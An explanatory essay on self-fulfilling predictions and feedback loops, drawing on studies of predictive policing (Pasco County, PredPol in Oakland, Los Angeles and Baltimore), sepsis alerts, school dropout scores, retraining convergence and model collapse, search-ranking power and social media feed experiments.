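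A 2020 investigation by the *Tampa Bay Times* found that the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, listed people it considered likely to break the law, based partly on their arrest records, and repeatedly sent deputies to their homes without evidence of a new crime. Deputies fined some of them or their families for things like long grass and missing house numbers. The office also kept a list of schoolchildren it thought might become criminals, which drew on their grades and records of abuse.

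Frequent visits make it easier to find offences, so the people on the list could acquire longer records without behaving any worse than their neighbours. A prediction that they would get into trouble with the police would then be self-fulfilling, but a prediction that they would commit burglary or violence would not. The office credited its programme with a fall in property crime, but the newspaper found similar falls in nearby jurisdictions. No controlled study measured how the visits affected the people visited. In a 2024 legal settlement, the office admitted violating residents' constitutional rights.

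### Sepsis alerts

Acting on hospital alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, clearly helped patients. Delays in treating sepsis are dangerous, and its early signs are easy to miss on an ordinary ward.

The SCREEN trial tested a sepsis alert system on 45 wards in five hospitals. According to its protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the system first calculated alerts on every ward without showing them to anyone. Every two months, the researchers switched on the alerts in five more wards, in random order, and nurses and doctors there then received the alerts and had to acknowledge them. The researchers could therefore compare patients who had the same warning signs but whose carers either knew about the alert or didn't.

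*Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports on a trial of 60,055 patients, in which fewer patients died in hospital within 90 days when staff received sepsis alerts. HealthDay's report of the same title (2024) adds that patients with an alert were more likely to be given fluids and to have a blood test for lactate, which helps doctors judge how serious sepsis is. These changes in treatment are a plausible reason for the fall in deaths. One weakness is that more wards had active alerts later in the trial, so the analysis had to separate the alerts' effect from other changes between 2019 and 2021, including the pandemic.

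According to NEJM Journal Watch, the system sent an alert when a patient had at least two of three warning signs. It did not use machine learning. The evidence for AI-based alerts is weaker. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes two studies in which deaths were 17% and 18.7% lower, but neither was randomized. The second study compared patients whose doctors confirmed an alert within three hours with patients whose doctors took longer. Doctors may respond faster on well-staffed wards or when a patient is obviously ill, so the alert may not be the reason fewer patients died.

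A randomized trial in Thailand found that machine learning alerts sped up sepsis treatment. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports that 68% of patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% of those receiving standard care.

Some AI alerts are inaccurate. An independent test of a widely used model from the software company Epic found that it caught only 33% of sepsis cases and that only 12% of its alerts were correct, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that low accuracy after deployment can also mean that doctors are preventing what the model predicts, but a hospital should not assume this without a comparison like the one in SCREEN.

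With sepsis alerts, unlike dropout warnings, staff know what to do, they can do it within hours, and patients almost always want the same thing as their doctors. A simple score with an effective response did more demonstrable good than Wisconsin's much more complex model.

### How well can anyone predict a person's life?

Scoring individuals makes most sense if the score captures something about them that a simpler rule would miss. For many life outcomes, it captures surprisingly little beyond what the simpler rule does. In one large project, hundreds of researchers used 15 years of data on American families to predict six outcomes, including children's school grades and whether the family would be evicted. The researchers could use any machine learning method, but even the best predictions were not very accurate and were only slightly better than those of a simple model with a few variables.

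*The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023) examines why such predictions fail, partly by returning to families in the same long-running study. One child, whom the researchers call Bella, had married parents with steady jobs and a happy early childhood. By 15 she was getting into fights and struggling in class, and she later dropped out of school. Some prediction errors come from having too few similar cases to learn from, and more data could reduce them. Others come from things that nobody recorded or that had not yet happened when the model made its prediction, and a better algorithm trained on the same information cannot remove them.

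Dropout in Wisconsin was easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues found an AUC of 0.80, which means the system would rate a random graduate as more likely to graduate than a random non-graduate about 80% of the time. Just under 70% of the pupils it labelled high risk still graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk pupils and nearly 97% of low-risk pupils. The system labelled about 11% of pupils high risk and 6% moderate risk, which implies that roughly a third of those who failed to graduate on time had been labelled low risk.

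Much of the system's accuracy also came from facts about schools and districts. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Within a given school, a pupil's test scores, race and gender were only weakly related to graduation. Adding individual details made the predictions slightly better, but Perdomo and colleagues show that choosing pupils by school and district alone would have raised graduation rates at least as much as using the individual details too. This assumes that the help works equally well for any pupil who is not already very likely to graduate.

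That assumption might fail if, say, tutoring helps only pupils with particular problems. The researchers also warn against applying the result to places with a very different social geography, such as New York City. But Wisconsin could probably have directed help just as well by giving struggling schools more money and staff, without putting a coloured label next to any child's name.

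## When models are retrained on data they have shaped

If the imaginary cancer centre had retrained its model on newer records, the new version would have learned that only 25% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive for six months. Doctors would then have had even more reason to withhold the treatment that worked.

Retraining creates a feedback loop because people act on each version's predictions, and developers fit the next version to the records that result. In the notation used earlier, if θₜ is the current model, the next one is the θ that minimises Risk(θ, *D*(θₜ)). Developers retrain models because old data go out of date, but the model's own predictions may have caused some of the changes in the new data.

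### Missing cases and changed outcomes

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers and distinguishes five types of feedback loop according to what a decision changes. All five can occur in lending.

| Feedback loop | What the decision changes | Example in lending |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes forward | People stop applying if the lender often rejects people like them |
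| Machine learning model | Which outcomes enter the training data | The lender sees repayments only from people who got a loan |
| Individual | People's actual characteristics | A loan helps someone build a business and become more creditworthy |
| Feature | How those characteristics appear in the data | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score |
| Outcome | The result that the model predicts | A high interest rate makes default more likely |

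The sampling and machine learning model loops determine which cases the lender sees. The individual and outcome loops change how likely people are to repay, and the feature loop changes only the evidence about them.

These differences matter when someone tries to fix a loop. A lender with no repayment records for rejected applicants could fill the gap by lending to a few of them at random. But if its high interest rates are causing defaults, more records won't help, because the defaults it recorded really happened. The lender would need to find out whether the same people would have repaid at a lower rate.

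Cases missing from the data can be hard to notice. Pagan and colleagues give the example of voice assistants that understand non-native speakers poorly. If those speakers stop using the product, the developers get fewer recordings of them, and the next version may understand them even less well. Meanwhile, the product may seem to work well for the people who still use it.

Feedback can also correct a model. Pagan and colleagues simulated a video site with two groups of users. In one version, users left if the site did not recommend a certain video, and their replacements tended to resemble the users who had stayed. The group less interested in the video shrank from 504 of 1,000 users to 89. In another version, the site at first underestimated one group's interest, but learning from that group's clicks almost eliminated the error.

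### When retraining settles down

In the earlier lending example, each extra point on an applicant's score adds a fifth of a point to their chance of repaying. The model trained on the original data gives applicants with steady incomes a score of 70%, and 74% of them repay. The retrained model gives them 74%, and 74.8% repay. The next model gives them 74.8%, and 74.96% repay. Each round of retraining cuts the remaining distance to the stable score of 75% by four-fifths.

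In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo and colleagues proved a general condition for this to happen. It involves three quantities:

- ε limits how far the data can shift when the model changes by a given amount.
- γ measures how sharply the model's error rises as its parameters move away from the best fit.
- *s* limits how quickly the slope of the error can change when the data or the parameters change. (The paper calls this β, which has another meaning below.)

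Retraining is certain to converge to a single stable model if ε < γ/*s*, which means that people's reactions to a change in the model are weak compared with how firmly the data determine the best model. The proof shows that each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most ε*s*/γ. If that number is below 1, the distance shrinks toward zero, so every starting model leads to the same stable model.

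Kehrenberg and colleagues note that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the conditions fails. The model's predictions can then alternate forever, as they would in the earlier example of pupils who pass only if their school helps them. The model predicts that the pupils will fail, so the school helps them and they pass. The retrained model predicts that similar pupils will pass the next year, so they get no help and fail.

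The guarantee extends to stronger reactions if the model does not affect some of the data. According to *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), ε can be twice as large if at least half of the data are independent of the model in every round. But these conditions are all hard to check in practice, because a lender rarely knows how its customers would react to a model it has not used.

### Strong influence without a runaway loop

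Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, has since studied models whose influence is too strong for that guarantee to hold. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) assumes that the average outcome is α*f*\* + β*f*, where *f* is the model's current prediction and *f*\* is a "stable signal" that does not depend on the model. On a video site, the outcome could be how long people watch a video, and *f*\* could reflect the video's quality. The prediction also affects how long people watch, because the site gives more prominence to videos with longer predicted watch times.

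Retraining sets the next prediction equal to the average outcome, so *f* becomes α*f*\* + β*f*. The prediction stops changing when it reaches α*f*\*/(1 − β). Each round multiplies the gap between the prediction and this value by β, so retraining converges from any starting point if β is between −1 and 1.

Suppose α = 0.2 and β = 0.9, so the model's influence is much stronger than the signal's. The prediction settles at 0.2*f*\*/0.1, or 2*f*\*. If *f*\* is 10 minutes for one video and 5 for another, the predictions settle at 20 and 10 minutes. The loop doubles both numbers, but the better video ends up with the higher prediction even if the first model ranks it lower. If the first model predicts 0 minutes for the better video and 30 for the worse one, the better video's prediction becomes the higher one after 14 rounds.

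If β is 1.2, predictions grow without limit. For the better video, they start at 0, rise to 2, 4.4 and 7.28 minutes, and exceed six hours by the twentieth round. Real viewers would stop watching long before that, so the formula cannot hold forever, but it shows how repeated retraining can keep pushing predictions higher.

Developers can prevent this with regularization, which adds a penalty for large predictions. If the penalty is δ*f*², each new prediction is the average outcome divided by 1 + δ, and when β is 1.2, any δ above 0.2 makes retraining converge. With δ = 0.6, the predictions settle at 5 and 2.5 minutes, which ranks the videos correctly, but people watch them for 8 and 4 minutes. Regularization therefore stabilizes the loop but leaves the predictions poorly calibrated, which matters much more when telling patients their risk than when ranking videos.

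Two rounds of retraining are enough to correct for this, as long as nothing else changes. Without regularization, the first two increases in the example are 2 and 2.4 minutes, so β = 2.4/2 = 1.2. Developers can then use β to calculate the stable signal. If viewers' tastes or their reactions to the site change between rounds, the result can be wrong.

Hardt's result is good evidence that a strong feedback loop doesn't have to make predictions grow without limit or hide the original signal. But retraining can still settle on the wrong order if the model influences some items more than others. Suppose β is 0.5 for the 10-minute video and 0.9 for the 5-minute one, perhaps because the site promotes the second more heavily. The predictions then settle at 4 minutes for the first video and 10 for the second, which ranks the worse video higher.

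The stable signal may also be something nobody wants to predict. If residents of one district always report fewer burglaries than residents of another, retraining will preserve that difference because it does not depend on the model.

### What this means for model collapse

Similar worries apply to language models, which increasingly learn from text that earlier models wrote. Researchers fear this could lead to "model collapse", in which quality declines with each generation of models.

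Hardt treats human-written text as the stable signal. If each new model learns from 10% fresh human text and 90% text generated by the previous model, the gap between the model and human text shrinks by 10% each round. After 22 rounds, less than a tenth of the original gap remains. The gap still closes if the share of human text falls over time, as long as it doesn't fall too quickly.

If developers keep all the old text, the model still improves, but much more slowly, and the gains soon become almost too small to notice. If each round adds text in the same proportions to the growing collection, halving the gap eventually takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as have already passed.

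These results suggest that a modest supply of human text can prevent collapse, and Hardt notes that earlier research also found real data can stabilise such loops. However, the analysis assumes that each model learns its training data perfectly, so a model trained only on its predecessor's output would be identical to it. Real models learn from limited samples and can lose rare words and ideas, and a small share of human text might not contain enough examples to restore them.

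### Why one district can get all the patrols

Hardt's result also requires every kind of case to keep appearing in the data. Police forecasts can break this condition, because officers discover crimes only where they go. Place-based predictive policing forecasts where crime will happen, unlike the lists of individuals discussed earlier. The best-known system, PredPol, used a method for predicting earthquake aftershocks, so each recorded crime temporarily raised the forecast for that area.

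*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the problem with an urn of coloured balls. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, red for district A and black for district B. Every day, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back, and a police officer patrols the district it represents. The officer has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in A and an 11% chance in B. If the officer discovers one, another ball of that district's colour goes into the urn.

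Let *x* be the share of balls that are red. On any day, the chance of adding a red ball is 0.10*x*, and the chance of adding a black one is 0.11(1 − *x*). The expected share of red among new balls is therefore

0.10*x* / [0.10*x* + 0.11(1 − *x*)].

When *x* is 50%, this comes to 47.6%, which is A's true share of the crime. But the new balls pull *x* below 50%, so the officer visits A less often and discovers fewer crimes there. When *x* reaches 40%, only 37.7% of new balls are red. The formula gives a number smaller than *x* for every *x* between 0 and 1, so *x* keeps falling toward zero, and in the long run B gets all the patrols although it has only slightly more crime than A.

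The records count B's higher crime rate twice. Officers discover more crimes there per visit, and they also make more visits.

If the two districts have the same crime rate, the expected share of red among new balls is *x*, so the patrols don't tend toward an even split. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely. If it starts with more, the old records largely determine the final split.

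Patrols can shift very slowly, however. If both districts start with 100 recorded crimes, a rough calculation that ignores chance suggests that B would need about 200,000 recorded crimes before it got two-thirds of the patrols. The shift is faster when crime rates differ more or when old records drop out of the data. Ensign and colleagues therefore also simulated PredPol, training it on only the latest 180 days of data.

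### What residents' reports change

Residents can report a crime even when no officer is nearby. Their reports shift patrols back toward the true crime rates, by an amount that depends on how much weight the reports have in the data. The table applies Ensign and colleagues' formula to the two districts, assuming residents report crime at the true rates.

| Data used for the forecast | Patrols in A | Patrols in B |
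|---|---|---|
| Discovered crimes only | 0% | 100% |
| 90% weight on discovered crimes, 10% on reports | 37.6% | 62.4% |
| Equal weight on both | 46.4% | 53.6% |
| Reports only | 47.6% | 52.4% |

In this example, even a small weight on reports prevents the complete takeover, and equal weights almost remove the distortion. Ensign and colleagues are more pessimistic, partly because the distortion is larger when crime rates differ more, which is also when forecasts are most useful. In their PredPol simulations, forecasts still seemed prone to runaway feedback even when the data included many reports.

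They propose a simple correction: discard some of the discovered crimes according to how often officers visit each district. Suppose A gets 90% of the patrols and B gets 10%. The police would then randomly discard 90% of the crimes officers discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. For every 100 patrols, 90 go to A, where the police keep a tenth of the discovered crimes, and 10 go to B, where they keep nine-tenths. The records then reflect nine patrols' worth of crime from each district, so any remaining difference comes from the crime rates. The police should not discard residents' reports in this way, because in the model the number of reports does not depend on patrols.

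Ensign and colleagues tested the correction with data from Oakland, California. A fair split of patrols between the two districts with the most recorded drug crime, based on estimated drug use, would have sent 56.7% to the busier one. When the urn model used only discovered crimes, it sent every patrol there without the correction. With the correction, the model settled at about 56.7%, and PredPol's forecasts fluctuated around that figure.

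The correction works only if discoveries and reports both reflect the true crime rates. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá in which the forecasts used only victims' reports. Districts where victims reported fewer crimes got fewer predicted hot spots, whatever their actual crime rates. Discarding discovered crimes would not have helped, because the data contained none.

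### The Oakland simulation

The Oakland data came from Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016), which compared police records with the true pattern of drug use. The true pattern of crime is usually unknown, but Lum and Isaac could estimate drug use by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched Oakland's residents. Their estimates suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. In the police records, however, drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two mostly non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere.

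They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. Police following its forecasts would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. The simulated patrols did not yet change the data, so this result reflects bias in the records rather than feedback.

Lum and Isaac tested for feedback by adding 20% more crime to the data wherever the algorithm sent police, assuming that patrols would find more crime there. The algorithm then gave increasingly high odds that crime was concentrated in the places it had already targeted. This shows what would happen if extra patrols found extra crime, but the 20% was not measured from actual policing.

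One objection to the simulation is that PredPol used reports of crime rather than arrests and did not forecast drug crime. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that the data also included drug incidents that did not lead to an arrest, and explains that the study used drug crime because surveys provided an independent comparison. That is a good reason to study drug crime, but the choice limits what the simulation can show about crimes such as burglary, because victims often report burglaries, whereas police usually learn about drug possession by finding it.

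### The Los Angeles trial

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) provides the only randomized evidence about PredPol's effect on arrests. Between 2011 and 2013, officers in three Los Angeles police divisions received daily maps marking 20 boxes, each 500 feet across, to patrol when they had time to spare. Each day, they were randomly assigned a map made by either the algorithm or a human analyst, and they did not know which.

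Officers made 326 arrests in the algorithm's boxes and 169 in the analysts', after an adjustment for the different number of days in one division. But the algorithm's boxes had about twice as much reported crime. Arrests per reported crime were similar in two divisions and lower with the algorithm in the third. Arrests across the divisions as a whole did not increase, so the algorithm seems to have changed where officers made arrests more than how many they made.

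The ethnic shares of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. This is some evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more biased than analysts did, but it does not show that the arrests were fair. If officers were already arresting too many Black or Latino people, unchanged shares would mean that the bias continued. There were also too few arrests in the boxes to rule out a moderate change. In the Southwest division, arrests of Black people in the boxes rose from 71 to 158, while arrests of white people stayed at 6.

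The Markup (2021) points out that PredPol's founders carried out this research. They stood to gain from a favourable result, but random assignment and the published arrest counts make the main comparison easier to trust.

### Why the trial did not test retraining

A runaway loop develops over many rounds, as each set of patrols affects the next forecasts. The Los Angeles trial could not isolate this effect because it switched between the algorithm and the analysts from day to day in the same divisions. If patrols on an algorithm day changed the crime records, both the algorithm and the analysts would have had those records the next day, so any long-run effect would have influenced both sides of the comparison.

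The trial's forecasts also used data less prone to feedback: reported burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, rather than arrests or drug discoveries. Brantingham and colleagues warn that the results might be worse if police used arrests or crimes that officers have more discretion to pursue. Each division took part for 167 to 239 days, and the study measured arrests rather than whether patrols became more concentrated over time.

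A proper test would use the algorithm in some police divisions but not others for several years, and retrain each model only on its own division's records. It would also need a measure of crime that does not depend on police, such as a survey of victims.

### The Baltimore simulation

Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore from January 1, 2019, starting with real crime records from 2018. They compared PredPol with two versions of traditional hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with a lot of past crime. One version used the last month of records and the other used a year or more. They varied the number of officers, the types of crime and whether residents reported crimes, which gave eight settings, and ran each setting 20 times.

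Each simulated officer had a 50% chance of detecting a crime in their neighbourhood, so two officers in the same neighbourhood had a 75% chance. The forecasts for the next day used the detected crimes and, in half the settings, a random 40% of all crimes to represent residents' reports.

PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. It also produced the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods' average share of police in five settings, and the smallest gap in police relative to crime in six. But its patrols became more unevenly distributed across neighbourhoods in all eight. Patrols also became more uneven in six settings with the one-month method and in three with the longer-term method. By the last day, the longer-term method was detecting the most crime in six settings.

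The direction of racial bias depended on which crimes the data included. When PredPol used only aggravated assaults, its patrols tended to shift toward Black neighbourhoods. When it used all crimes, they shifted toward white neighbourhoods in most settings. The feedback loop also did not always strengthen steadily, because changes in reported crime sometimes moved patrols elsewhere.

The simulation is evidence that predictive policing is not uniquely biased, since the older method had similar problems. A city that cancels its software but keeps sending officers wherever they found crime last month still has a feedback loop. But the simulation treated police records as a complete list of crimes, so it could not measure bias already in them. It also gave every neighbourhood the same reporting rate.

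| Study | Data used for forecasts | Could patrols change later forecasts? | Could patrols prevent crime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland simulation | Recorded drug crimes | Yes, by an assumed 20% | No |
| Los Angeles trial | Reported burglaries and vehicle crimes | Only through reported crime, with the same records available on both kinds of day | Yes |
| Baltimore simulation | All crimes or aggravated assaults | Yes, through simulated detections | No |

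Police patrols can make a crime forecast self-defeating by preventing the crimes it predicts. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill, 2020) reports a year-long experiment in Pittsburgh that switched extra patrols between the two halves of each police zone every week. Officers had instructions to talk to residents and avoid aggressive enforcement. Predicted hot spots with extra patrols had 25.3% fewer serious violent crimes than those without, and the researchers found no sign of excessive arrests. Foot patrols reduced crime, while car patrols had no clear effect.

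Police following later forecasts will send fewer officers to a place if patrols there prevent crimes that residents would have reported, but more if patrols mainly uncover offences that nobody would have reported. A patrol can do both, so whether patrols in the same place keep increasing depends on which effect is stronger and which crimes the model is trained on.

Outside experiments, police departments often have too little information to tell whether forecasts have shaped their data. Reporters for The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) analysed real PredPol forecasts but could not establish whether officers had spent time in the predicted areas. Few departments answered when asked, and those that did could not remember or said the forecasts had not led to arrests. Without records of where officers went, nobody can apply Ensign and colleagues' correction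 either.

### Predictive policing in 2026

Some police departments have stopped using these systems. A law journal note by Momi lists cancelled contracts with Palantir or Geolitica (formerly PredPol) in Arizona, New Orleans, New Jersey and Santa Cruz.

Other companies still sell similar tools. Spitler (2026), in *Fighting Pre-Crime?*, reports that Palantir has marketed the latest version of its Gotham software to police as a way to pinpoint where crimes may happen. SoundThinking sells ResourceRouter, which plans patrols automatically. Its website quotes a police chief in South Bend who credits the software with helping to reduce violent crime.

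SoundThinking presents ResourceRouter as an alternative to predictive policing. The company's *Predictive Policing Alternatives* claims that the software avoids perpetuating the biases of older models, partly by using other data alongside crime records. The other data could weaken a feedback loop, as residents' reports do in the urn model, but the effect would depend on how much weight the software gives to crimes that officers discover and on whether patrols also affect the other data.

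At a workshop described in National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), one speaker said that AI-driven forecasts of crime locations could become an integral part of police software, and another called for more randomized trials. According to National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), a third argued that the risks and benefits depend largely on what police do in response to a forecast. The Pittsburgh results support this view. An officer who walks around talking to people may prevent a robbery without adding to the crime records, while one who searches passers-by for drugs may make arrests that lead to another patrol there the next day.

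## When rankings and suggestions shape the choices they predict

A video site collects the most data about the videos it promotes, much as police learn most about crime in the places they patrol. The site's recommender system, the software that chooses what each visitor sees, predicts how likely the visitor is to click on each video and puts the most likely ones at the top. Developers then evaluate and retrain the system using clicks that the videos' placement helped cause.

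Suppose video A gets clicks from 30% of the visitors who notice it, and video B from 40%. Everyone notices the top position, but only half notice the second. An early version of the model wrongly ranks A first. A then gets clicks from 30% of all visitors and B from 20%, so the data seem to confirm the ranking. If the model had ranked B first, B would have got 40% and A 15%, which would also have seemed to confirm the ranking.

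B gets clicks from 40% of the visitors who notice it, so from second place it can overtake A's 30% click rate only if more than 75% of visitors notice it. Developers can correct the data by dividing B's click rate by the share of visitors who noticed it. If half noticed it and 20% clicked, B's true rate is 40%. But to learn that share, developers have to shuffle the order occasionally and see how the clicks change.

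### Performative power

In 2022 Moritz Hardt and others proposed performative power as a measure of how much a platform can influence people in this way. It is the largest average change in people's behaviour that the platform could cause by replacing its current algorithm with another from a given set. If *z*₀(*q*) is what happens in case *q* under the current algorithm, and *zₐ*(*q*) is what would happen under an alternative *a*, then performative power is the expected size of the difference between the two, averaged over cases, for the alternative that makes this average largest.

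For example, let the outcome be 1 if a person clicks on a shop and 0 if they don't. Suppose that with a different ranking, ten people out of every 100 would click on the shop who otherwise wouldn't, and ten who otherwise would click wouldn't. The shop's total traffic would stay the same, but the platform's performative power would be at least 0.2, because the platform could change what 20 people in 100 do.

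There is no single figure for a company's power, because the number depends on the outcome, the people and the alternatives considered. The number also measures only what a platform could do. *When Predictions Shape Reality* points out that a firm with a lot of this power can steer people toward outcomes that earn it more profit, but a firm could also use the power to show people better results.

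### Moving the top search result

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured part of this power without help from the search companies. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that, before each results page appeared, randomly left it unchanged, swapped two of the top three results, or removed some of the adverts and shopping boxes. The extension recorded the position of each click but not the search terms. In about four months it collected some 45,600 usable clicks, almost 99% of them on Google.

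The top result normally got 43% of clicks. When the extension moved it down one place, it got 24%. Moving it down two places reduced its usual share by 27 percentage points. Google's performative power over clicks on the top result was therefore at least 0.27 for these searches. The true value could be much higher, since the extension tested only small changes.

Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. Judged by clicks alone, each ranking would have looked correct, so all of them were stable in the sense defined earlier. Quality still mattered. Google's own top result got more clicks in first place than the other results did when the extension put them there.

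A result that fell from first to second place kept about 56% of its clicks. If position affects other results the same way, the second result would need to be about 1.8 times as appealing as the first to get more clicks. Small mistakes in a ranking could therefore last a long time, while large ones would show up in the click data.

The experiment grew out of a competition case in which the European Commission accused Google in 2017 of steering clicks away from ordinary search results and toward its own product-comparison service. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that on searches with a shopping box, moving the top result down one place, combined with the effect of adverts and boxes, reduced its clicks by 66%. Those searches made up only 3.2% of the data. The researchers then considered a hypothetical site that gets 80% of its search visitors from Google, mostly while it ranks first or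 second, and estimated that Google could influence about a third of that traffic.

The researchers contacted the participants personally, so the exact percentages may not apply to everyone. The swaps were also occasional and hard to notice. If the top results became permanently worse, people might look further down the page or use another search engine. An experiment on Bing cited in the European case had to stop after a week because users were sensitive to the drop in quality.

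### A music chart turned upside down

Salganik and Watts's *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008) tested the effect of false popularity in an online market where 12,207 people could listen to and download songs by unknown bands. The market showed how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song, whereas participants in the search experiment were not told that the top result was popular. Once real counts had built up, the researchers reversed them for some later visitors, so the most popular song appeared to be the least popular and vice versa.

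For most songs, the false popularity became partly real. Only the chart differed between the two versions of the market, so the result meets Biggs's condition for a self-fulfilling prediction. But the very best songs recovered in the long run, and the reversed chart as a whole did not come true. People also downloaded fewer songs in total, presumably because the chart led them to songs they liked less.

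In an earlier experiment by the same researchers and Peter Dodds, *Experimental study of inequality and unpredictability in an artificial cultural market*, some of the 14,341 participants could see which songs earlier participants had chosen. Stronger social influence made the songs' success more unequal and harder to predict, although the best songs rarely did poorly. A popularity chart can therefore look accurate from day to day while making it harder to forecast at the start which songs will be hits.

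*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* offers an explanation for why the best songs would recover. Even if many people choose the most popular option, a substantial number may choose the best one instead. Their choices make the better option more popular, which gives later visitors a reason to choose it too.

Whether a few independent listeners can make the best song popular depends on how the others copy. Suppose 10% of each day's visitors choose the best song regardless of the chart, and the rest choose songs in proportion to the previous day's choices. If the best song starts with 10% of the choices, it gets 19% the next day and more than half after six days. But if the rest all choose the song at the top of the chart, and that is a different song, the best song stays at 10%. A platform that gives one item most of the attention is closer to the second case.

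### Feeds during an election

Social media feeds are harder to study because researchers want to know how they affect people's opinions as well as their clicks. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. An algorithmic feed reorders these posts and may add some from other accounts, usually prioritizing those it predicts the user will respond to.

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. According to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), these users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. None of this detectably changed their political attitudes. Other experiments in the same collaboration reduced posts from like-minded sources or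 posts that other users had reshared, and those had no detectable effect on attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

These results are good evidence that turning off the algorithm for a few months does little to change people's politics. They are much weaker evidence that the algorithm never had an effect, because the participants had already been using it. It could have changed which accounts they followed, and posts from those accounts would still have filled their chronological feeds.

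### Switching X's algorithm on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility on X, formerly Twitter, in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023 they paid American users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, and 4,965 people completed the study. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

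News organisations wrote 27% of the posts in the chronological feed but only 11% in the algorithmic one, while the share from political activists was about 22% in the chronological feed and 27% in the algorithmic one. The algorithmic feed also had larger shares of conservative posts (17.1%, compared with 14.6%) and liberal posts (33%, compared with 32%). Its posts had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed.

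The table shows what people did and believed by the end. The first two results columns cover people who started on the chronological feed, and the last two cover those who started on the algorithmic one.

| Outcome | Stayed on chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed on algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
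| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Thought criminal investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Did not view Ukraine's president positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Switching the algorithm on clearly affected all four outcomes, while switching it off had no clear effect on any of them. An index of all the questions about policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction among those who switched the algorithm on. Party identification and hostility toward the other party did not change. The algorithm had large effects on what people saw, but smaller effects on which accounts they followed and what they believed.

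The accounts people follow may explain why switching off the algorithmic feed had no effect. People who switched to that feed began to follow more conservative activists. The researchers had data from a smaller group who had installed a browser extension, and they examined the chronological feeds that the switchers in this group would have seen if they had gone back. Those feeds had 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

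However, no participant switched the algorithm on and then off again. The researchers infer that its effects last by comparing people who had chosen different feeds before the study began. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but the groups may have differed in ways nobody measured, such as how much they wanted to control what they saw.

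X's algorithm was designed to hold people's attention, and nothing in the study suggests that it predicted their views on Ukraine, so the shift in opinion looks more like a side effect than a prediction coming true. The accounts people followed are a better example of the paradox. The algorithm showed people activists' posts because it predicted a response, and some of those people then followed the activists, which they would not have done with the other feed.

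The effects also depend on the platform and its owner. An algorithm that promoted both sides equally might influence individuals just as strongly without moving the average.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed what people saw in X's algorithmic feed. Their browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which marked political posts that fitted at least four of eight categories, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. For a week during the 2024 election campaign, the extension moved these posts far down some people's feeds and added more of them to others'. The study had 1,256 participants, including control groups whose feeds stayed the same.

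People who saw 91% fewer of these posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw 23% more ended up 2.5 degrees cooler. The researchers say each change is about as large as three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. Seeing more of the posts also made people angrier and sadder while they were using X, but this effect had disappeared by the final survey.

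This seems to conflict with Gauthier and colleagues, who found no change in hostility toward the other party, but the experiments changed different things. Piccardi and colleagues targeted the posts most likely to cause hostility, while X's own algorithm also added a lot of entertainment.

Piccardi and colleagues found that moving hostile posts down had no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. People who saw fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46% of what they saw, compared with 0.74% in the control group, and liked 4.15%, compared with 4.96%. These differences could be due to chance in a study of this size, but if they are real, a platform could lose money by moving hostile posts down.

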